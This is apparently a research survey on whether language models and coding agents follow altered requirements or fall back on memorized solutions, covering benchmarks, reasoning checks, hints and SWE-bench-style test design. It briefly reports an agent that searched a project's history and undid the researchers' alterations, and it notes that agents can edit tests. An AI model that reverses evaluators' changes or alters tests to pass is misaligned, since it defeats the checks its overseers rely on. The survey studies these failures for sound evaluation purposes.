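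Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested newer models on 684 programs from CRUXEval, giving each program ten new inputs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.1% on the original inputs and 99.4% on the new ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 99.1% to 79.6%. It scored about 76% when they kept the original inputs but renamed the variables or restructured the code.

A change of prompt had much the same effect. When the instructions also asked GPT-5.2 to consider data types and possible errors, it scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the new ones. The gap disappeared because the score on the originals fell sharply. One explanation is that GPT-5.2 had learned the answers to the published questions in their usual format, and could otherwise predict about three-quarters of the outputs. But the new prompt also made it predict errors that didn't occur, in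 about 4% of the cases it had previously got right. Counting how many of its wrong answers on the new inputs matched the old outputs would help show whether it had learned the published answers.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, set a harder test of following altered code. Models received the formal rules of a small version of C and had to predict the final values of a program's variables. In one condition, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that + meant subtraction and < meant "greater than". In another, unfamiliar symbols from an ancient Caucasian script replaced the operators. These symbols act as a control, because the model still has to get their meanings from the rules, but no familiar meaning interferes.

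| Model | Ordinary meanings | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% or 63% | 84% or 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% or 100% | 79% | 94% or 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% or 100% | 97% or 98% | 94% or 100% |

The pairs of figures come from two ways of writing the rules. o3-mini, which never reverted on a mutant in the earlier study, lost at least 37 points when familiar operators changed their meanings and at most 16 when the operators were unfamiliar symbols. The old meanings therefore probably interfered with its answers. Thimmaiah and colleagues' design would suit a reversion check well, because running each program under the ordinary rules would give the answer expected from a model that had ignored the new ones. The programs in the table have a median of 19 lines. On randomly generated programs with a median of 794 lines, even Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from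 69% to 26% or 39% when operators exchanged meanings, and to 47% or 49% when they were unfamiliar symbols.

Length also limits how far the near-perfect scores of 2025 generalize. The small-language inputs were lists of three to five numbers, and the LeetCode solutions had at most 800 characters. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) reports that, in its strongest setting, 93.0% of final-output predictions were correct for shorter inputs but only 77.0% for longer ones.

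### Reading a program and writing one

Output prediction gives the model a complete program, and tracing it line by line always produces the right answer. A model that writes code from an altered problem statement has no such procedure and has to work out how the change affects the whole program. In Edit B (the largest sum of a run of at least two elements), for example, a few extra words require a new recurrence. o3-mini's perfect record on mutated list functions is therefore weak evidence that it would follow changed requirements when writing code.

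High reversion when models read code may not carry over to writing it either. The mutated `slice` is a broken version of a useful function, and nothing in the prompt draws attention to the broken part. An edited requirement states the new behaviour in words, and the new task is usually sensible. *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026) found that results depend on the task even when models only read code. When asked to describe mutated programs, models often detected the mutation but still presented the changed behaviour as intended.

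## Checking whether the model noticed the change

A model that answers a variant with the old program may have overlooked the edit, noticed it and then dropped it, or understood it but been unable to write the new program. The reversion share includes all three cases. To tell them apart, the researcher can ask the model what the variant requires, read its reasoning, or point out the change and let it try again. Most of the evidence on these checks comes from mathematics and puzzles, so it is less certain how well they work on code.

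| When asked about the task, the model | After a hint, it | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the old task | Solves the variant | It overlooked the edit |
| Describes the new task | Solves the variant | It understood the edit but didn't apply it |
| Describes the new task | Still fails | The variant is too hard, or the old solution persists |
| Describes the old task | Still fails | It misreads the statement, perhaps because the wording is unclear |

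### Asking what the variant requires

The simplest check is to show the model the statement in a fresh conversation and ask what the program must do. If it describes the original task, it has misread the statement. A correct description is weaker evidence, because a model can copy the phrase "at least two elements" without using it.

A better test is to ask the model for the output on a small input where the original and altered problems have different answers. For Edit B (the largest sum of a run of at least two elements), [5, −9] works well because the answer is −4 instead of the original's 5. The question should be separate from the programming task, since asking it first may alert the model to the change.

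Wu and colleagues checked whether models understood the changed conditions in each of their altered tasks. For code, they asked models to solve HumanEval problems in ThonPy, an invented version of Python that numbers list positions from 1 instead of 0, and they used simple list lookups as the check. Across all 11 tasks, GPT-4 usually passed the checks but still did worse under the changed conditions, so misreading the instructions probably doesn't explain most of the drop.

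Their drawing task shows that a model can pass a check that it noticed the change and still fail the task. GPT-4 had to write code that drew an object rotated or upside down, along with a straight line that also had to move. In the published examples, it always placed the line correctly. It left a house and a penguin upright, which looks like reversion to the usual orientation. It turned a cake and a unicorn but drew them badly, which looks more like difficulty.

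### Reading the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a researcher can check whether it mentions the changed requirement. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reasoning never mentions it. In the original problem, a boat that does 15 km/h in still water sails downstream for 8 hours on a 3 km/h current, and the return trip takes 12 hours. In the variant, the boat drifts downstream for 8 hours instead, so it covers only 24 km and the return trip takes 2 hours.

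OpenAI's o1 still answered 12. The summary of its reasoning included the speeds and the 8 hours but not the drifting, which suggests that o1 overlooked the edit. When the problem statement used both "floating" and "drifting", o1 recognized the difference.

In other cases, the model mentions the change and then rejects it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, describe a puzzle about a pair of "permanently infertile" rabbits, whose number never grows. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and produced the Fibonacci sequence, which is the answer to the famous version. Another puzzle included an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and a model treated that statement as a typo.

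Huang and colleagues sorted 20 wrong answers on MATH-Perturb by the method used to reach them. Ma, Xie and colleagues had already done this kind of sorting in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024), using altered versions of three types of problem from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short questions with tempting wrong answers. They tested ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and GLM-4, and later o1-preview.

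In one type of original problem, the total cost is the sum of two items' prices. The variant uses distances instead, and the routes to the two items share a stretch that should be counted only once. The five models' average accuracy fell from 99.1% to 1.5%, and 95.9% of their errors came from adding the two distances, as in the original. On the other two types, using the original method accounted for 52.8% and 51.4% of errors. o1-preview averaged 10.0% on the altered problems.

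Ma and colleagues also tested five researchers from their own laboratory, each of whom answered a fifth of the problems. Their accuracy fell by 14% on the shared-route variants and rose on the other two types. The shared-route variants were therefore somewhat harder, but added difficulty is a poor explanation for a fall of 98 points. Five colleagues are too few to estimate precisely how people in general would do, and the models are long out of date. We also can't tell from the method used in a wrong answer whether the model overlooked the shared stretch or failed to see why it mattered.

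### Separating misreading from rigid reasoning

Jang and colleagues tried to make that distinction with ReasoningTrap, a set of 164 altered problems. It has 34 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, 50 from the hardest level of the MATH dataset, and 80 puzzles on ten themes. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to generate 1,100 edits to the mathematics problems and kept the 84 that passed checks by o4-mini and a human annotator.

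For each attempt, GPT-4o mini judged from the first 15 paragraphs whether the model had perceived the conditions. The measure p-pass@k is a version of pass@k that takes this judgement into account. For k = 1, it is

p-pass@1 = correct attempts that perceived the conditions / all attempts that perceived the conditions,

or zero if no attempt did. If the model perceives the conditions in 12 of 16 attempts and gets six of those 12 right, its p-pass@1 is 50%. A low value means that the model often went wrong after apparently understanding the problem. These are results for the puzzles:

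| Model | Perceived the conditions | p-pass@1 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 84.2% | 74.3% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 96.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 89.3% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 79.7% | 65.9% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 94.1% | 70.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 94.1% | 69.4% | 65.6% |
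| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 73.0% | 40.9% | 30.2% |
| QwQ-32B, its reasoning counterpart | 97.7% | 39.1% | 38.4% |

Qwen3-32B identified the conditions but still failed in about 59% of all its attempts with thinking on, compared with about 22% with thinking off. Longer reasoning evidently gave this model more opportunity to discard conditions it had identified. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no such effect.

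Jang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are usually more rigid than their base models. But the judge was given a lenient rule, which counted an attempt as perceiving the conditions if any part of it resembled any step of the reference solution. Fifteen paragraphs may also cover all of a short answer but only the opening of a long one. If so, wrong answers from models that don't reason at length are more likely to be excluded from the calculation, which raises those models' p-pass@1. This matters for the bottom two rows, where QwQ-32B solved more puzzles than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct but had a slightly lower p-pass@1.

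The judge also missed some attempts in which the model must have perceived the change. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in about a third of the attempts where the judge marked the conditions as not perceived. The judge found perception in only 39.8% of o4-mini's puzzle attempts, possibly because OpenAI doesn't reveal that model's full reasoning.

Their other measure, the contamination ratio, tracks how much of the reasoning follows the old solution. It is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the old solution than to the new one. To measure closeness, they use an embedding model to turn each paragraph and both reference solutions into lists of numbers, then compare the lists using cosine similarity.

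Among attempts in which the model perceived the conditions, accuracy hardly changed until the contamination ratio reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. In the reasoning models' wrong answers, contamination also tended to increase as the reasoning went on. This fits the idea that a model can briefly consider the familiar approach without harm but often fails once that approach dominates its reasoning. It doesn't show that the familiar approach caused the failure, since a model that is already stuck may return to what it knows. The ratio also counts every paragraph as closer to one solution, even if the paragraph contains only "let me check that again".

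Some answers marked wrong may be correct. Three of the six altered mathematics problems that the paper prints as samples have faulty reference answers, so a model that solved them correctly would be marked wrong. One reference answer accepts x = −1 for an equation whose denominator is zero at that value. Another is for a problem that asks for the least value of a + b, where b can be any number above 1, so no least value exists. The third gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of a fraction that can equal 1/84.

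### When the reasoning doesn't explain the answer

Written reasoning may not show what produced the answer. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) asked models to write the reasoning behind a student's wrong answer. Sometimes a model solved the problem correctly, then added an unjustified step to reach the wrong answer in the prompt. In one case, it derived 18, then changed the calculation to get 36. This shows that models can write steps to fit a given answer, but it doesn't establish how often they rationalize their own answers, because the prompt required them to reach the wrong one.

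Mistakes in the reasoning can also be irrelevant to the result. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error along the way. In eight, the error was part of an exploratory attempt or the model explicitly repaired it. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two. A passage about Kadane's algorithm in a model's reasoning is therefore a reason to suspect reversion, but confirming it requires checking the program.

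### Pointing out the change

A hint tests the explanation more directly because it changes what the model attends to without changing the variant. If the model succeeds after a hint that only repeats a requirement from the problem statement, it could already write the program, so difficulty is unlikely to have caused the earlier failure.

The researcher also needs to rerun the same failures without a hint, since some reruns will succeed by chance. In Yan and colleagues' benchmark, o1 solved an average of 29.9% of the altered problems per attempt, but solved 43.0% at least once in five attempts. Suppose a model reverts on 36 variants, then solves six of them when rerun without a hint and 24 when rerun with one. The hint then accounts for about 18 recoveries, half of the reversions.

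If the model still fails after the hint, it may lack the skill, the hint may be too vague, or the model may be repeating the familiar solution despite detecting the change. The new program can help narrow this down. A faulty attempt to enforce the two-element minimum suggests difficulty, but unchanged Kadane's algorithm could mean either that the model is repeating the familiar solution or that it is the closest program the model can write.

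Yan and colleagues' benchmark, RoR-Bench, provides the largest set of results on warnings. It contains 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary-school level, and 57 pairs with images. Across 25 model settings, scores on the text problems averaged 52 percentage points lower for the variants than for the originals.

The warning told models that the problem was correct and that they should follow its literal meaning. It didn't say what had changed. In another test, the prompt included the original problem and its solution as a worked example:

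| Model | Originals | Originals, with warning | Variants | Variants, with warning | Variants, with worked example | Variants, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1% | 86.2% | 29.9% | 41.0% | 38.2% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.9% | 79.0% | 26.6% | 37.2% | 32.7% | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 77.3% | 72.4% | 26.8% | 35.4% | 29.5% | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 86.1% | 22.7% | 26.3% | 28.4% | 29.0% |
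| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9% | 44.4% | 20.9% | 31.9% | 24.6% | 34.9% |

For the nine models in the main comparison, the warning raised the average score on variants by about 8 points, the worked example by 5, and both together by 12.5. Yan and colleagues wondered whether models were correcting what they took for typos. The warning should have prevented that, so typo correction probably explains only a small part of the drop. Although the worked example gave models the old solution to copy, it helped more than it hurt, perhaps because seeing both versions made the difference easier to spot.

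The large remaining gap doesn't prove recitation, because Yan and colleagues didn't control for difficulty. They report no solve rates for people, and they chose originals that leading models could already solve, which produces some drop by itself. They also required a completely different approach for every variant. Thirty-two of the text variants have no solution, such as one that asks when two cars driving apart will meet, and rejecting a question is a different skill from answering it. But leaving these out would raise o1's score on the variants only from about 30% to 34%, and many of the others, like the drifting boat, look no harder than their originals.

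Jang and colleagues tried three hints on Qwen3-32B, one for each way they had seen models go wrong: overinterpreting the problem, distrusting it, and attending to only part of it. The best hint raised the model's score from 29.6% to 42.7% on the altered AIME problems and from 30.6% to 40.5% on the altered MATH problems. No hint changed the score on the original problems by more than 3 points, well within the margin of error.

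The model still did far better on the originals, but another of their experiments makes difficulty an unlikely reason on the AIME problems. When they made Qwen3-32B answer after 2,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved 51.5% of the altered problems and 28.7% of the originals. Without that limit, it solved 29.6% of the altered problems and 72.8% of the originals. The altered problems evidently needed less work, yet the model did worse on them with more reasoning. The result was less clear on MATH, where the model still did better on the originals under the same limit. More reasoning doesn't always hurt, since o4-mini improved on both sets when it used more effort.

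A failed hint is much easier to interpret when the variant is clearly easier than the original. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) removes the trick from 30 riddles by changing a few words. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the reader only has to count the days. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) also made famous puzzles trivial, but it instructed writers to keep trying until large models failed, so its failure rates are little evidence of how common such failures are.

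### Hints that change the task

A hint can make the variant easier if it contains part of the solution. For Edit B, "a run must contain at least two elements" only repeats the requirement. Adding that the program must always keep the previous element gives away the new recurrence, so success after the hint would no longer be evidence against genuine difficulty. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) compared feedback that listed only the suspect steps in failed mathematics solutions with feedback that included explanations, which sometimes stated the corrected value. A hint that follows the list format is safer.

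In *Bridging the Gap between User Intent and LLM*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions about a programming problem before solving it, then added clarifications wherever the answers were wrong. In their main example, the model's first program subtracted numbers repeatedly and ran out of time. The model succeeded after the clarified statement suggested the Euclidean algorithm. They attribute the original failure to a misunderstanding of the requirement, but the hint supplied a faster method, so the recovery doesn't show whether the model had misunderstood the requirement or lacked the method.

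Hints can also hurt performance on the original problems. In RoR-Bench, the warning nearly halved Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the originals. The model took problems too literally and refused to say whether a coin game was fair because the problem hadn't defined fairness. The gap between originals and variants shrank from 61 points to 12.5, but only 11 points of that reduction came from better answers to the variants, so the change in the gap greatly overstates the warning's benefit.

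A hint that implies a mistake is risky for similar reasons. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that asking models to explain and fix code biased them towards finding defects in correct programs. So the researcher should quote the requirement without calling the model's earlier program wrong, and give comparable hints on original problems and on variants that the model already solves.

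A false hint is another useful control. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) gave code models confident instructions that pointed to the wrong location for a bug. For a variant, the false hint could point to a requirement that hadn't changed. If the false hint helps as much as the real one, the benefit probably comes from a more careful second attempt.

### What similar checks on code have found

Li and colleagues' questions are close to a restatement check for programming, though the problems were unaltered. Their method improved on earlier ones by about 8% to 30% on average, depending on the benchmark. We can't tell from these gains how often models misunderstand a requirement, because the method also let models try again when their programs failed the public tests.

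As another check, they hid key phrases in the problem statement and asked the model to fill them in from the program it had written. On a variant, the researcher could hide the edited phrase. If the model fills in the original requirement, its program probably implements the old task, but running the program on inputs for which the two versions require different outputs would show this more reliably.

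*When Talk Isn't Code* most clearly contrasts knowing about a requirement with implementing it. The missing defence in its DNS programs was checking the letter case of returned names. 13 of the 14 models could describe this defence when asked, but none had included it. After the paper added it to the specification, five models that had left the weakness in all three of their programs left it in none.

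Kimi 2.6 and MiniMax 2.5 still left the weakness in all three programs. The counts don't show whether they ignored the new paragraph or implemented it incorrectly. The earlier omissions don't show how often models overlook a stated requirement, because the original specification didn't mention the defence.

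## Applying the checks to repository tasks and program repair

In a repository task, the model works on a whole software project instead of a single function. It runs as an agent, reading files, editing them and running commands until it submits a patch (a set of changes to the project's files). The problem statement is usually an issue (a bug report or feature request). A researcher can edit the requirement in an issue and check whether the agent still submits the original patch. But a match is weaker evidence of memorization here, because the old requirement also remains in the project's tests, documentation and the code that calls the changed function. An agent can follow any of these without having seen the original patch.

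*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) shows how strongly old text can steer an agent. In its 40 projects, AGENTS.md, the instruction file for agents, no longer matched the code. Adding a single sentence raised the share of the agents' choices that matched the existing code from about 4% to 91.4%. Without that sentence, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. The models' memories were the same with and without the sentence, so memory can't explain the difference.

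Outdated instructions seem to do less harm when following them visibly fails. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), one documented test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed. Agents recovered in 130 of 133 encounters with outdated instructions and still fixed the bug. For one model, Sonnet, the outdated command added about two tool calls per run. An old test of a changed requirement is more dangerous because it still runs and looks like a valid instruction.

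### Sorting the old tests

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench attach two lists of tests to each issue. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail before the fix and must pass afterwards, while PASS_TO_PASS tests already pass and must keep passing. After a requirement edit, either list may contain tests that require the wrong behaviour.

Suppose a library's function `parse_duration` converts text such as "2h" to seconds. Since the last release, a number without a unit has caused an error. The original issue asks for such numbers to be read as seconds again, and the variant asks for minutes. Another function, `retry`, passes its time limit to `parse_duration` as a plain number of seconds. The researcher applies the old and new reference patches to separate copies of the project and runs every test on both:

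| Test | With the old patch | With the new patch | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2h" gives 7200 | Passes | Passes | Keep |
| "0" gives 0 | Passes | Passes | Keep |
| `retry` with a 30-second limit stops after 30 seconds | Passes | Passes | Keep |
| "90" gives 90 | Passes | Fails | Break |
| "90" gives 5400 | Fails | Passes | New |

Evaluators should leave out tests that fail with both patches or whose results vary between runs. They should also run the whole test suite. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. The test for `retry` could easily be in another file.

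Someone should then read each test in the "break" group and confirm that the edited issue requires it to fail. If the `retry` test had been in that group, the likely reason would be that the new reference patch mistakenly left `retry` unchanged.

The tests in the "keep" group also need to be read. The test for "0" passes with both patches, but if it is named `test_plain_number_is_seconds`, the agent still sees the old rule in the name. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) found that coding agents repair tests that fail after a change but overlook outdated tests that still pass, because nothing signals a problem.

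### Scoring the expected difference

Before running any agent, the researcher should write down how the new patch ought to differ from the old one. In the example, "90" gives 5400 instead of 90, `retry` adds an "s" to the number it passes, and the documentation says minutes. Everything else should stay the same. The tests for this difference then get their own score:

| Submitted patch | Break tests | New tests | Keep tests |
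|---|---|---|---|
| The original patch (reversion) | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Reads minutes, but leaves `retry` unchanged | Fail | Pass | The `retry` test fails |
| Reads minutes and updates `retry` (solved) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Still raises an error for "90" | Fail | Fail | Some fail |

A single score would hide these distinctions. If the project has 400 old tests, the original patch passes all of them and fails only the new one, so its pass rate looks excellent. The usual all-or-nothing score counts the original patch and the patch that forgot `retry` as the same failure, although only the original patch ignored the edit. Any code comparison should again cover only the lines where the two reference patches differ.

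Agents can edit tests, so researchers should grade patches in a fresh copy of the project with their own test files. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of a harder repository benchmark, grades every patch in a clean container for a similar reason. Whether the agent updated the old tests is worth recording, but it is weak evidence of reversion. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that contributions made with agents were less likely than human ones to modify or delete existing tests, so an agent may follow the new requirement and still leave the old test behind.

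The researcher can also run the agent's own tests against the old reference patch. If they all pass, the tests don't check the changed requirement.

### Separating recall from obedience to the repository

To find out how much reversion comes from the repository, the researcher repeats the task after removing the old tests and documentation. Doing the same with newly written issues, whose patches no model can have seen, helps to isolate recall. These reversion rates are invented:

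| | Published issues | Newly written issues |
|---|---|---|
| Old tests and documentation in place | 30% | 21% |
| Old tests and documentation removed | 12% | 4% |

Removing the old material lowers reversion by 18 points on published issues and 17 on new ones, so most reversion comes from agents following the old material in the repository. Without it, reversion is still 8 points higher on published issues than on new ones, most likely because of recall if the two sets are otherwise similar. The remaining 4 points may come from agents overlooking the edits or solving an easier task instead.

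A third version of the project should have its tests and documentation updated to the new requirement. This version is easier, since a test that expects 5400 gives the agent an example of the right answer, and it therefore can't replace the version with the old material removed. But it helps identify difficulty, because an agent that still fails when everything in the project agrees with the issue probably can't make the change. Callers such as `retry` are harder to handle, because removing them may break the project and updating them does part of the agent's work. Choosing edits that affect no callers is simplest for this comparison.

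Agents may also look up the old patch or restore deleted material. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent searched the project's history, found that the latest commit contained the researchers' alterations, and undid them. Supplying the project as a single commit with no earlier history prevents this, and blocking internet access stops the agent from finding the published fix. Neither precaution affects what the model remembers from training.

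An agent might also write the new behaviour, see an old test fail, and change the code back. Saving a copy of the project after each edit and running the "break" and "new" tests on every copy would reveal this. If "90" gave 5400 halfway through the run and 90 at the end, the agent had noticed the changed requirement and could implement it, so the failing test is a better explanation than difficulty.

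### Effort as a sign of difficulty

Pass rates can hide differences in effort for agents, as they did for students given altered exam questions. Mahmud and colleagues measured pass rates and effort on 28 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. They left each issue unchanged and rewrote the surrounding code without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables, swapping the branches of conditions or inserting code that never runs.

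They tested four models, each with two agent programs, mini-SWE agent and OpenCode. For every issue, each combination made 20 attempts on the original code and one on each of 20 rewritten versions. Trying each rewritten version once is a sensible use of a limited budget, because the results then reflect variation between rewrites as well as the agent's randomness.

The proportion of issues resolved fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark, but the drop was statistically significant in only six. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro, and three issues accounted for about two-thirds of it. For a single issue, 20 attempts per condition are enough to detect only changes of roughly 25 points or more, so a study of reversion would also have to pool many issues.

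Costs rose more consistently. Among successful runs, token costs on SWE-bench Verified increased in all eight combinations, by 4.0% to 22.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, costs rose by 8.8% to 12.6% with OpenCode and hardly changed with mini-SWE agent. The rewrites therefore made the agents do more work even where they barely affected success.

Some of this extra cost comes from longer files rather than harder reasoning, because some of the rewrites add length and longer files are more expensive to read. The number of steps can also be misleading. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus with mini-SWE agent took about 20% fewer steps on the rewritten code, but it wrote more than twice as much per step and cost 4.0% more overall. Researchers should record steps, tokens read and tokens written separately.

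For a requirement edit, it is useful to compare the cost of successful runs on the original issue and on its variant. If agents solve both equally often but spend 40% more on the variant, the edit has probably made the task harder. Rewording the original issue to a similar extent, without changing the requirement, gives an estimate of how much cost new wording adds by itself. The cost of failed runs may help too, since an agent that reproduces a remembered patch should finish quickly. But an agent that overlooked the edit should also finish quickly, so a cheap failure alone doesn't establish recall.

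### Tests for memorized repairs

In program repair, the model receives a faulty function and must return a corrected one. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, tested seven models on bugs from Defects4J and from GitBug-Java, a newer collection. They rewrote the faulty functions without changing their behavior. Success rates on Defects4J fell by 4.1% (GPT-4o) to 15.98% (Llama 3.1).

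The falls correlated strongly with negative log-likelihood, which is low for text that a model predicts easily. De Koning and colleagues take this as a sign that models do better on bugs they have memorized. That is a reasonable interpretation, but conventional code is also predictable, and rewriting may make it less conventional. The smaller falls on GitBug-Java also fit their interpretation, although its bugs date from 2023 and may not have been new to later models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in 2025.

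As with other meaning-preserving edits, these falls don't measure reversion, since a recited copy of the original fix would usually still pass.

A study presented in 2025 at FSE, a software engineering conference, came much closer to a reversion check. It treated memorization as a question for a statistical hypothesis test:

1. Assume that the model has not memorized the fix.
2. Choose an event that would be very unlikely under that assumption.
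3. If the event occurs, reject the assumption.

One such event was an exact match between the model's correct fix and the developers' fix. On Defects4J, 78.83% of GPT-3.5's correct fixes and 87.42% of CodeLlama-7b's were exact matches. Many bugs, like very short programming tasks, have only one obvious answer, so these figures are less informative than they look. The match rate on bugs that the model can't have seen is a better guide to how surprising a match is.

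The study's other result was stronger evidence. The researchers changed the faulty code so much that a model should no longer have produced the original fix, yet GPT-3.5 still produced it for 81.82% of bugs and CodeLlama-7b for 88.24%. This closely resembles reversion after a requirement edit. Recall is a likely cause, but a leftover comment, name or test that describes the old behaviour could also lead a model to the old fix, so the repository controls apply here too. Both models are also several generations old.

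In the same study, most existing methods of detecting memorization did worse than guessing on these repairs, so De Koning and colleagues are wise to treat log-likelihood as supporting evidence rather than proof.

### Repairs after an API migration

In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse of a requirement edit. The requirement stays the same, but a new version of Python, Node.js or SQLite changes how the program behaves. In one case, a value that used to print as `Priority.HIGH` now prints as 3. The model has to repair the program to restore its old results.

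The researchers run the unrepaired program, which they call stale, on the old version of the software to get the expected outputs. They also run it on the new version to check whether the test inputs can detect a program that nobody has repaired. With typical inputs, the stale program failed in only 34 of 52 tasks, so a model could have returned it unchanged and passed the other 18. Adding one input based on the release notes made it fail in all 52, which the researchers had required when they wrote those inputs.

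The extra input also caught many other wrong repairs. When models wrote whole programs, these shares of the wrong programs that ran without errors still passed:

| Model | Typical inputs only | With the release-note input |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6-luna wrote only 23 such programs, so its figures are imprecise, but they suggest that one discriminating input may not be enough to catch a stronger model's mistakes. In a related experiment with prepared repairs, some of the wrong repairs that passed had a slightly wrong limit. Testing several inputs on either side of a changed limit would catch more of these.

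The study's results are also a good reason not to let a model sort the old tests. GPT-5.6-luna wrote up to three extra inputs per task from the release notes, and only 7.0% of a fixed list of wrong repairs passed with them. When the researchers kept only the inputs whose old output the model labelled as still required, the share rose to 15.7%, because the model had often mislabelled the inputs that revealed the change. Running the tests with both reference patches avoids relying on the model's judgement.

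Chen, Zhu and colleagues mainly report how many wrong repairs passed, not a reversion share. They could calculate that share by running each wrong repair and the stale program on the new software, then counting the repairs that produce the same wrong outputs as the stale program.

### Agent benchmarks with changing requirements

A brief search found no agent benchmarks from 2025 or 2026 that change an issue's requirement and report how often agents submit the original patch. The closest is *SWE-Shift* (2026), which introduces a change while the agent is working. It has ten scenarios for each of 12 kinds of change, including changes to the requirements. Some requirements remain after the change, while others may be added or withdrawn.

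Tests for the withdrawn requirements would make a reversion check possible. But an agent in this benchmark has already begun the old task, so it may stick to the old requirement because of its earlier work. Giving another agent the changed requirement from the start would show how much the earlier work matters.

Two other benchmarks change the repository but not the requirement. *SWE-Touch* (2026) inserts edits that conflict with the task and presents them as the user's. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gives agents issues that are already fixed. An agent that tries to fix one anyway may be acting on the report without checking the code, which is a different failure from ignoring a changed requirement.

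*SWE-Bench Pro V2* would be a good source of original tasks for a proper study. It repaired or retired 480 of the earlier version's 731 tasks, and the best systems now solve almost all that remain, so a system that failed a variant could usually have solved the original. The published fixes are also older than the models tested, so the models may have seen them in training.
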